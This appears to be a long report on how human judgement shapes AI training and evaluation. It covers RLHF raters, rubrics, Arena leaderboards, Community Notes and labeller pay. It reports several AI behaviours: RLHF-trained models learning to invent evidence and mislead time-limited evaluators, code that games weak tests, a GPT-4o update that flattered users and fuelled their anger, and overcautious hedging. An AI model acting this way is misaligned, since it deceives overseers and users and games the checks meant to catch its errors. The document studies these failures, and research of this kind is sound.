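Much of what models learn from these labels is what developers want. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Labellers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's even when it had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

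Labels also reflect the raters' shortcuts. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, and warned them that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites. The workers still often preferred replies with links that did not work, though they could have checked the links with one click. In a separate test, the researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work, one that admitted to not knowing and one that explained fluently but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the incorrect reply much higher. That reply was unlike the model-written text used to train the reward model, which may partly explain the mistake.

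In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked annotators to mark the errors and rate the answers. Assertive wording distorted how many factual errors annotators perceived, and annotators preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. The finding about annotators matters more here, because it suggests that assertive wording is a likely source of errors that annotators share.

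Raters can also teach the opposite habit, excessive hedging. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, so the labellers rewarded hedging and the reward model picked it up. Raters can see an answer's tone much more easily than its accuracy, whether they favour confidence or caution.

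### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

A rater's preference for confident answers would do limited harm if people could still recognise the wrong ones after the model was trained. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could do so by having them judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

One task used the QuALITY reading questions, which several debate experiments also used. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage but did not have time to read it carefully. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run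 it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from judgements that people had made without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies. No suitable set of human judgements existed for the programs, so the researchers imitated one. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

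| | Reading, labels without time limit | Reading, Chatbot Arena labels | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in wrong outputs approved | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, evaluators approved 41.0 per cent of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 per cent afterwards. After RLHF, more than half of their verdicts on all outputs were wrong.

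Evaluators' comments suggested that this happened because the reading model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false conclusion. They also suggested that the programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for, though the programs still failed the full set of tests.

This is stronger evidence than a company record because training was the main difference between the two sets of outputs. But the models, at about seven billion parameters, were small even for 2024, and all the evaluators worked under time limits. The programming reward came from tests, so that column shows what happens when models are trained on a check that resembles the raters' own. It does not show what the models would have learned from human labels on programs.

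### An update that flattered users

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and three days later began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post published that May, OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model tried to please people, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

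The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

OpenAI had mixed evidence before the release. Its automated tests had good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the larger group of users, who were judging whether they liked the answers, than to the expert testers, and later called that the wrong decision.

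When a model flatters a user, the user's rating may reward the flattery that makes the answer bad. A paid rater reading the same conversation has less reason to be pleased, because the flattery is aimed at someone else.

The case is persuasive because the explanation fits both the mechanism and the experiments. But OpenAI did not publish results for the same update without the user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. Company records generally have this weakness because a new release usually changes the base model, data, instructions and labellers at once. The company also decides which failures to report.

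Developers also now disclose less about their labellers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' published methods, reports that most InstructGPT labellers were under 35 and about nine in ten had a degree, based on a voluntary survey with 19 respondents. It found no such information for GPT-4 or later work. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mentions workers on data platforms who select preferred answers and test safety, but does not report how many there were or how often they agreed with one another.

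### Whether better raters would solve it

One could reply to this evidence that the developers hired the wrong people or hurried them, and training raters does make a difference. In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers feedback, holding office hours and paying by the hour, and the mismatch largely disappeared.

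Paying for accuracy is less promising on its own. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators on their reading task twice as much for a right verdict as for a wrong one, and those on their programming task up to nine times as much. Models still misled the evaluators more easily after RLHF. None of these studies varied only the pay, so the bonuses may have reduced this effect without preventing it.

Giving judges more time has had mixed results. People gave the labels behind the first column of the table above without a time limit, yet training on those labels made wrong answers more convincing by about as much as training on the Chatbot Arena labels did. However, the labels came from experiments by Khan, Hughes and colleagues in which the judges could not read the story, and unlimited time could not make up for that missing evidence. In *WebGPT*, well-educated contractors spent about ten minutes on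 each comparison and had sources to consult, yet agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, though their task was harder than comparing two short summaries. Discussion had a larger effect among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, who agreed on about 95 per cent of comparisons after talking them over. This shows that they could settle on a common standard, but they might have shared a mistake.

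Expertise helps most when other raters lack the necessary knowledge, as the gap between specialists and other scientists on GPQA showed, but experts still disagree with each other. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test made of real work tasks, in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared finished work from their own occupations. They agreed 71 per cent of the time, close to the rate for labellers in the early datasets, though the tasks and scoring were different.

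In the calculation with 16 answers, if experts reduce the share of wrong answers that look better than right ones from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that such an answer wins falls from 56 to 15 per cent. If the developer then picks from 64 answers instead of 16, the chance rises to 47 per cent. Better raters make the same amount of training safer, but developers can lose most of the gain if they respond by training harder against the raters' judgements. Critiques by models, which help a rater notice flaws, have the same limit unless they keep exposing new kinds of error as the model changes.

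### Specialists and written rubrics

According to developers' documents from 2025 and 2026, people still compare answers, as they did in the early papers, but developers also ask specialists to write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. A model then checks each answer against the rubric.

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, is a well-documented example. It tests models on 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to create it. They wrote 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. A criterion might require the model to recommend emergency care, or penalise it for naming an unsafe dose. The procedure is:

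1. Physicians write criteria for a particular conversation and give each one between −10 and 10 points, according to how much it would help or harm.
2. The model under test writes the next reply.
3. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether the reply meets it.
4. A program adds up the points and divides by the highest total a reply could earn.

Suppose the user's neighbour is unconscious. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance at once and 5 for explaining how to check breathing, and deducts 8 for suggesting the neighbour be given a drink. A reply that recommends both the ambulance and the drink scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13 per cent. Unlike a single preference label, the rubric records the dangerous advice separately.

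The physicians decide what matters in a reply and how much, and the AI judge checks whether the reply contains it. OpenAI tested the AI judge against physicians on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The AI judge matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven areas, which supports using it for the narrow task of checking replies against physicians' criteria.

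Physicians did less well at writing the replies. They could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but their edits to answers from its April 2025 models did not raise the scores. Their knowledge was still useful for setting the standard when it no longer helped them rewrite the answers, and human oversight relies on this difference between judging and producing. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the physicians were not writing with the rubric's many points in mind.

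Developers also use rubrics for training, not only for tests such as HealthBench. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, from July 2025, used rubric scores as the reward in medicine and science. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese company's model from December 2025, describes a reward model for general tasks that applies a separate rubric to each prompt. A rubric's omissions matter more when developers train on it, because the model gets no reward for avoiding a harm that no physician listed. The model can also raise its score by mentioning everything that might be in the rubric.

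### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can train a model without a judge. DeepSeek's report on its R1 models, published in January 2025, describes an experimental version called R1-Zero that learned from mathematics and programming problems. Software compared its final answers with stored ones or ran its programs on test cases. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit one during long training.

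People still choose the problems, supply or approve the stored answers, and decide which tests a program has to pass. They do this once per problem, however many attempts the model makes, so even careful expert work takes little time per attempt. The danger is that a wrong program can pass the tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from an automatic check that accurately measured whether a program passed two simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed both but failed the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

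Many important questions have no stored answer to check a model's response against. For general requests, DeepSeek trained the final version of R1 with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so R1 still depended on the kind of judgements used to train earlier systems.

### Feedback guided by written principles

Anthropic replaced some of those judgements with those of an AI model that follows written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies using short principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. A model then compared pairs of replies using similar principles. The researchers trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

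The approach began with a list of short rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

People write the principles, decide which should prevail when they conflict, and judge whether the trained model behaves as intended. Written principles are easier to inspect than thousands of labellers' choices. If the model hedges too much, a developer can look for the sentence that encourages it, whereas Ouyang and colleagues could only suspect a connection between their instructions and the labellers' choices.

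Principles help when raters disagree about the standard, much as rewritten instructions did for Nakamura and colleagues' coders, but they cannot supply missing knowledge. An AI judge told to prefer the more truthful of two answers must still be able to identify which one is true, and if it is wrong about a subject, it will make the same mistake in every comparison on that subject. The reward model will learn that mistake as readily as it learned the workers' preference for dead links. When one AI judge supplies all the labels, there may be no disagreement to alert the developer.

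## Observation of open voting platforms

The companies in those records chose their labellers and told them what to look for. On open platforms, volunteers decide what to judge and by what standard, and anyone can see the results. Two are directly relevant to AI oversight. On Arena, visitors compare answers from AI models. On Community Notes, users of the social network X rate short corrections to other people's posts, and AI systems now write some of the corrections.

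### From votes to scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the first of these sites in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and in January 2026 the company behind it shortened the name to Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of its voters, describes the procedure:

1. A visitor types any prompt they like.
2. The site picks two models and displays their answers side by side as Model A and Model B.
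3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models.
4. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the models' names.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote. Visitors bring their own prompts, so the questions resemble real use and developers cannot prepare for a fixed test. However, this also means there is no answer key.

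To rank the models, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns reward-model scores into probabilities. On the scale used for the ranking, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. If R_A and R_B are the two models' scores, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

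A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly if both have been compared with some of the same other models. Only differences between scores matter, so if voters become harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues they have, every model can seem worse to them while the ranking stays the same.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes. Four days earlier the total was 9,191,536 (Arena, 2026), an increase of roughly 12,600 votes a day. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon ranked second with 1,520. With a 7-point lead, Carbon should win 51 per cent of the votes between the two. It should win 78 per cent against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points.

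The top two were effectively tied. A week earlier, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed a margin of error of ±10 points for the leader, based on 4,273 votes, and ±5 points for the runner-up, based on 20,779.

### Mistakes that voters miss

Chiang and colleagues checked the voters' judgements against those of more careful readers. They drew 160 votes from each of two pairings, GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts online.

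Voters agreed with individual students 73 to 83 per cent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time in one pairing and 79 per cent in the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the voters' lower agreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 in 81 per cent of cases, and the two students did so in 87 and 89 per cent. On Arena's scale, the voters' preference corresponds to a lead of about 250 points and the students' to about 350. Random mistakes by voters narrow the measured gap between two models but leave them in the right order.

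Rare errors hardly affect the scores even when voters notice them. Suppose two models are equally appealing, but one gives a dangerously wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. If voters caught every such answer and always voted against it when the other answer was sound, the safer model would get 52.5 per cent of the votes. Its score would be 17 points higher, about the gap between first and fourth place in November. If voters caught none of the errors, the safer model would have no lead, however many people voted.

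The operators cannot easily find out which voters to trust. They have few questions with known answers to test voters on. The Dawid–Skene method needs many judgements per person, but by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* adds that the public data do not identify voters, so outside researchers cannot tell whether one person voted many times. However, Chiang and colleagues built a test for voters whose choices looked unusual. At its stricter setting, it flagged 13 of 25 people who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and one of 25 ordinary users.

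In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. Software extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins a second, factual contest. By default, the combined score gives 25 per cent of the weight to these contests and the rest to the votes.

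The agents had checked more than two million claims by then. Answers in the text ranking contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87 per cent of all claims were true. If false claims were spread at random, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). The share would be lower if false claims were concentrated in a few answers.

Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than the others, and most of the favourites lost points as Arena increased the weight on accuracy. Some conflict between popularity and accuracy is unavoidable, because a refusal contains no false claims, while an informative answer makes more claims that could be false. The agents can also be mistaken. Arena adjusted their estimates using human-verified claims, but a common error on the web could mislead both the agents and the models. Even so, the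 weak relationship is a good reason not to treat a high Arena score as a sign of accuracy.

### Length and layout

Voters notice an answer's length and formatting at a glance. In 2024 the operators introduced "style control", a version of the ranking that estimates how much these features affect votes. Its formula includes the difference between the two answers in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold type. Length had by far the largest effect in the operators' first analysis. If s is the number of points that A's style is worth in a given comparison, then

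P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + s)/400))

The program estimates the models' scores and the effects of style together. Suppose it finds that doubling the length of an answer adds 70 points. If a model always writes twice as much as its rival and wins 60 per cent of their contests, the two models get the same score, because length alone accounts for its lead.

The correction cannot distinguish padding from a fuller explanation, so it removes credit for both. It also does not adjust for features the operators have not measured, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. Arena argues that style deserves some credit because a good answer has to communicate well, and that attractive answers that hide errors are the deeper concern.

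The operators use the same technique for other biases they find. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May they began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons. They added one term because voters in these chats tended to favour the answer on the left, and another because models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

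### Picking the version that voters like best

A developer can also use the votes to choose which model to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on Arena and published only the score they preferred. LMArena disputed several of their conclusions in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

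| Criticism by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months | Any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive |
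| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | The difference is within the margin of error |
| Closed models received 61.4% of the voting data | Open models made up 40.9% of the official figures |
| Adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes |
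| The site had quietly retired 205 of 243 models but listed only 47 as retired | The site will mark retired models clearly |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues' figures imply that open models received 38.6 per cent of the data, close to LMArena's 40.9. LMArena is right that chance can explain the gap between the identical copies, whose margins of error were about 20 points either way. But a company that submits several copies and publishes the best result benefits from chance. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. With margins of 10 points, it would score about 10 points too high, which is near LMArena's estimate. Singh and colleagues' estimate is less certain, since a summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten versions.

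Fresh votes remove this excess but not real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, their scores differed by 38 points. LMArena replied that it is good to help developers find their best model. But "best" here means the one voters prefer, so choosing among 27 versions also favours qualities that voters wrongly like.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells an evaluation service, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service brought in annualised revenue of $100 million.

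Meta's Llama 4 showed how a score could mislead the public. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but it was not the version people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version.

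That version was 260th in November 2026. Newer models account for some of the fall, but versions of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 were still 101st and 177th. Tuning a model for voters can therefore move it a long way up the ranking, although it is unclear from this episode whether the customised version was less accurate.

Arena is good at measuring which of two answers its visitors prefer for their own prompts, but those visitors may not resemble other users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77 per cent of the early conversations were in English.

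### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Arena pools everyone's preferences, so a large group with the same taste can decide the result. Community Notes on X is designed to prevent this. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

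The method dates from the platform's time as Twitter. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, called it bridging-based ranking. Its core works like this:

1. The program turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.
2. It predicts the rating that person u will give note n:

   predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the same for every rating. The rater term i_u is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The note term i_n is high for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side.
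3. It adjusts these numbers to fit the predictions to the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on the rater and note terms than on the viewpoints, so the program explains a rating by viewpoint where it can.
4. X shows the note if i_n is high enough. The published method has used a threshold of 0.40.

The program infers raters' viewpoints by finding people who tend to like and dislike the same notes, so it needs no separate information about their politics.

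Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Based on earlier ratings, 90 of the raters are in camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 are in camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall term is 0.3 and every rater term is zero. This example leaves out the penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Camp A: found it helpful | Camp B: found it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term | Result |
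|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Not shown |
| Second note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which fits the ratings exactly. Viewpoint explains most of the support for this note, so the note's own term stays below 0.40. The second note has less support overall, but viewpoint explains none of it.

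People in different political camps probably make fewer of the same mistakes than people in one camp, so agreement between them is better evidence than a simple majority. Requiring this agreement helps only with mistakes that divide the camps. If 80 per cent of both camps believe the same false statement, a note repeating it scores as high as a true note with the same support. A true note that one camp rejects scores too low to be shown to readers.

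### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Independent evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. In 2024 a team including John Ayers, a public health researcher at the University of California, San Diego, checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent of them entirely accurate. Good published evidence exists on vaccines, so the result may not hold for breaking news or disputed political claims.

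Most notes never appear on a post. In a field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 18 per cent of human-written notes earned "helpful" status. Raters rejected another 4 per cent, and about 78 per cent got neither verdict. The successful notes took a median of 5.9 hours to reach that status, and many people may have read and shared a post by then.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, found that people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. This doesn't show that the notes were accurate, because a persuasive but mistaken note might also reduce sharing.

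### AI writers and human raters

Since 2025, Community Notes has also become a working example of a crowd supervising AI output. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models both write notes but only people rate them, with the bridging method determining which notes are shown. Developers can then use the ratings to improve the AI writers.

One practical reason to keep AI systems from rating notes is that they might approve a note because it resembles their own writing. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges chose their own answers 70 per cent more often than people chose them.

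*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers contributed to an 86 per cent increase in notes that raters found helpful and X showed widely. Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note, so AI writers extended coverage. Human notes often did well on fast-moving or nuanced subjects.

The field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* allows a closer comparison:

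| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Earned "helpful" status | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated "not helpful" | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Neither verdict | 85.81% | 77.85% |
| Median time to "helpful" status | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours |

Human notes succeeded more often overall, but raters also rejected more of them. Among notes that got a verdict, 92 per cent of the AI notes and 81 per cent of the human ones were rated helpful. This doesn't prove that the AI notes were better. The AI writer could not submit as early as people could, so its notes collected fewer ratings, which the scoring method penalises. This could also explain its lower success rate and longer delay.

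The AI writer also had a higher success rate than 85 per cent of human writers, even though its notes did worse than the average human note. This can happen if a minority of successful writers produce a large share of the notes. Anyone comparing AI systems with "the average human" therefore has to specify whether that means the average writer or the average note.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a newer arrangement in which people help revise AI notes as well as accept or reject them. A language model drafts a note after someone flags a post. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the model revises it. The cycle continues until the note has a stable "helpful" rating or two weeks have passed. A volunteer who knows one relevant fact can contribute it without writing a whole note.

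An AI writer can produce as many notes as its operator will pay for, but every note needs ratings from volunteers with different viewpoints, so volunteers' time limits how far the system can grow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design* describes two models that save some of that time by predicting which posts deserve a note and which notes are unlikely to succeed.

Using raters' verdicts to train or select AI notes carries the same risk as RLHF, that the notes become more appealing without becoming more accurate. The bridging method reduces the reward for one-sided appeals, but the growth figures could reflect either greater accuracy or broader appeal.

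### Evidence without an answer key

Observation is most reliable for conclusions about the votes themselves. Arena's records can show that visitors prefer one model's answers to another's, because the site chooses which models to pair and hides their names. Community Notes' records can show that volunteers with different viewpoints are willing to rate AI writing and find some of it helpful.

Comparisons of AI and human notes on Community Notes are harder to interpret because writers choose their posts and raters choose which notes to read. AI and human notes may succeed at different rates because the AI notes deal with easier subjects or appear later. Researchers could remove these differences by having a person and an AI system write about the same randomly chosen posts, then releasing the notes at the same time.

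Measuring accuracy would still require an outside check. Professionals could research a random sample of the notes without knowing who wrote them or how the volunteers had rated them. If 95 per cent of human notes and 90 per cent of AI notes were accurate, a study would need about 430 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The sample should include notes that X did not show, because researchers cannot tell from displayed notes alone how many accurate ones the raters had kept off the site.

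## Cost and speed of human judgement

Arena's visitors and the volunteers on Community Notes judge for free. AI developers pay for most of the other judgements they use, and they can estimate the bill in advance:

cost = items × judges per item × (minutes per judgement / 60) × hourly rate + screening + rejected work

Screening means finding people capable of the task and training them to do it. Rejected work is labour the developer pays for but discards, for example because a worker failed questions with known answers.

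If a developer wants three people to compare each of 10,000 pairs of answers, at five minutes per comparison, the work takes 2,500 hours and costs $77,500 at $31 an hour, a widely quoted average. Onboarding and first assessments can take two to three hours per person, according to *AI Trainer Salary*, an applicant guide by Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models. If 250 people share the work and the developer pays each for 2.5 hours of onboarding, that adds $19,375. Replacing one judgement in ten adds $7,750. The total is $104,625, or about $10.50 per pair.

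Hiring 50 people instead of 250 would cut the onboarding cost to $3,875, but the labels would reflect the habits of fewer people. Hiring through an intermediary such as Mercor costs more. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that contractors' pay is 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's gross revenue. At that ratio, the developer would pay between $149,000 and $174,000 for the same labels.

### Where the hourly rates come from

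The $31 average comes from Mercor's guide, which pooled figures from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed in early 2026. News coverage has repeated it, including an article by Dagens PS, a Swedish business site. Such averages depend heavily on the job title. In June 2026, ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs (NOW HIRING)* gave $40.50 an hour, while its *Professional Ai Trainer* gave $27.04 and listed at least one job that involved teaching a company's staff to use AI. The $31 figure is good enough for a rough budget, but it isn't based on payslips.

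Mercor claims much higher average pay for its own contractors. Fortune (2026) found a figure of $86 an hour on the company's website in January, and another Mercor page gives more than $95. Dagens PS reports $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from chief executive Brendan Foody's interview with Fast Company.

Mercor's own totals allow a rough check of the $111 hourly average. The company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. A magazine feature excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* says that 30,000 is the number who work in a given week. Each would then earn about $930 a week, which is $111 an hour for about eight hours of work but $47 an hour for 20. Fortune reports that some contractors log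 ten hours a week and others 40 or more, so the higher claims may be closer to advertised rates than to typical earnings.

Other data workers earn far less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a trade union and an advocacy group, found median pay of $15 an hour. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that Mercor ended a project that more than 5,000 people had worked on and offered contractors a new one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor said some of the reported details were inaccurate.

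Job advertisements cover more of the market, but they record what platforms offer rather than what workers earn. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in December 2026. The same job board compares platforms in *The AI Training Rate Card*.

| Workers | Hourly rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
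| US data workers | $15 (median) | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Entry-level AI trainers | $12–25 | Job sites and listings, pooled by Mercor |
| AI trainers in general | $31 (average) | Job sites, pooled by Mercor |
| All advertised roles | $50 (median) | Advertisements collected by AITraining.jobs |
| Mathematics and science, open to US residents | $90 (median) | Advertisements collected by AITraining.jobs |
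| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements, reported by Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements, reported by Dagens PS |

Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category includes both surgeons and bookkeepers, so part of the gap probably reflects whom each platform is trying to recruit.

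High pay doesn't always buy specialist judgement. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a trained video editor who applied for a job paying up to $45 an hour described captioning clips and rating generated videos, work that many people without her training could do.

Developers' move towards specialists has raised the cost of a judgement. Five minutes of a general worker's time costs $2.58 at $31 an hour. A doctor who charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes costs $50, about 19 times as much. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. The higher price is worth paying where general workers lack the knowledge to judge.

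AI companies may not find enough specialists quickly, even if they can pay for them. Foody told Fast Company that AI companies wanted three to four times as much expert work as Mercor could supply. He has an interest in making that market look attractive, but a shortage would be consistent with the advertised rates.

### Unpaid waiting and shortened tasks

The budget formula counts only the hours a developer pays for. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 66 per cent of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker who is paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.76 an hour overall.

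More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

Bianet, a Turkish news site, published an account from a communications specialist it calls Victoria, who graded AI outputs for a leading laboratory through an intermediary. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. During that time she kept refreshing the screen for new tasks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changed guidelines.

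Bianet also reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time in task queues. Together with the survey, the settlement suggests that Victoria's experience was not unusual, though it doesn't establish that every claim was true.

Short time limits should do the most damage on difficult items. A worker who needs three minutes for easy comparisons and 15 for hard ones can meet a six-minute limit on the easy ones, but on the hard ones she has to guess, give up the pay or find a shortcut, such as asking a chatbot. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique AI and requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this.

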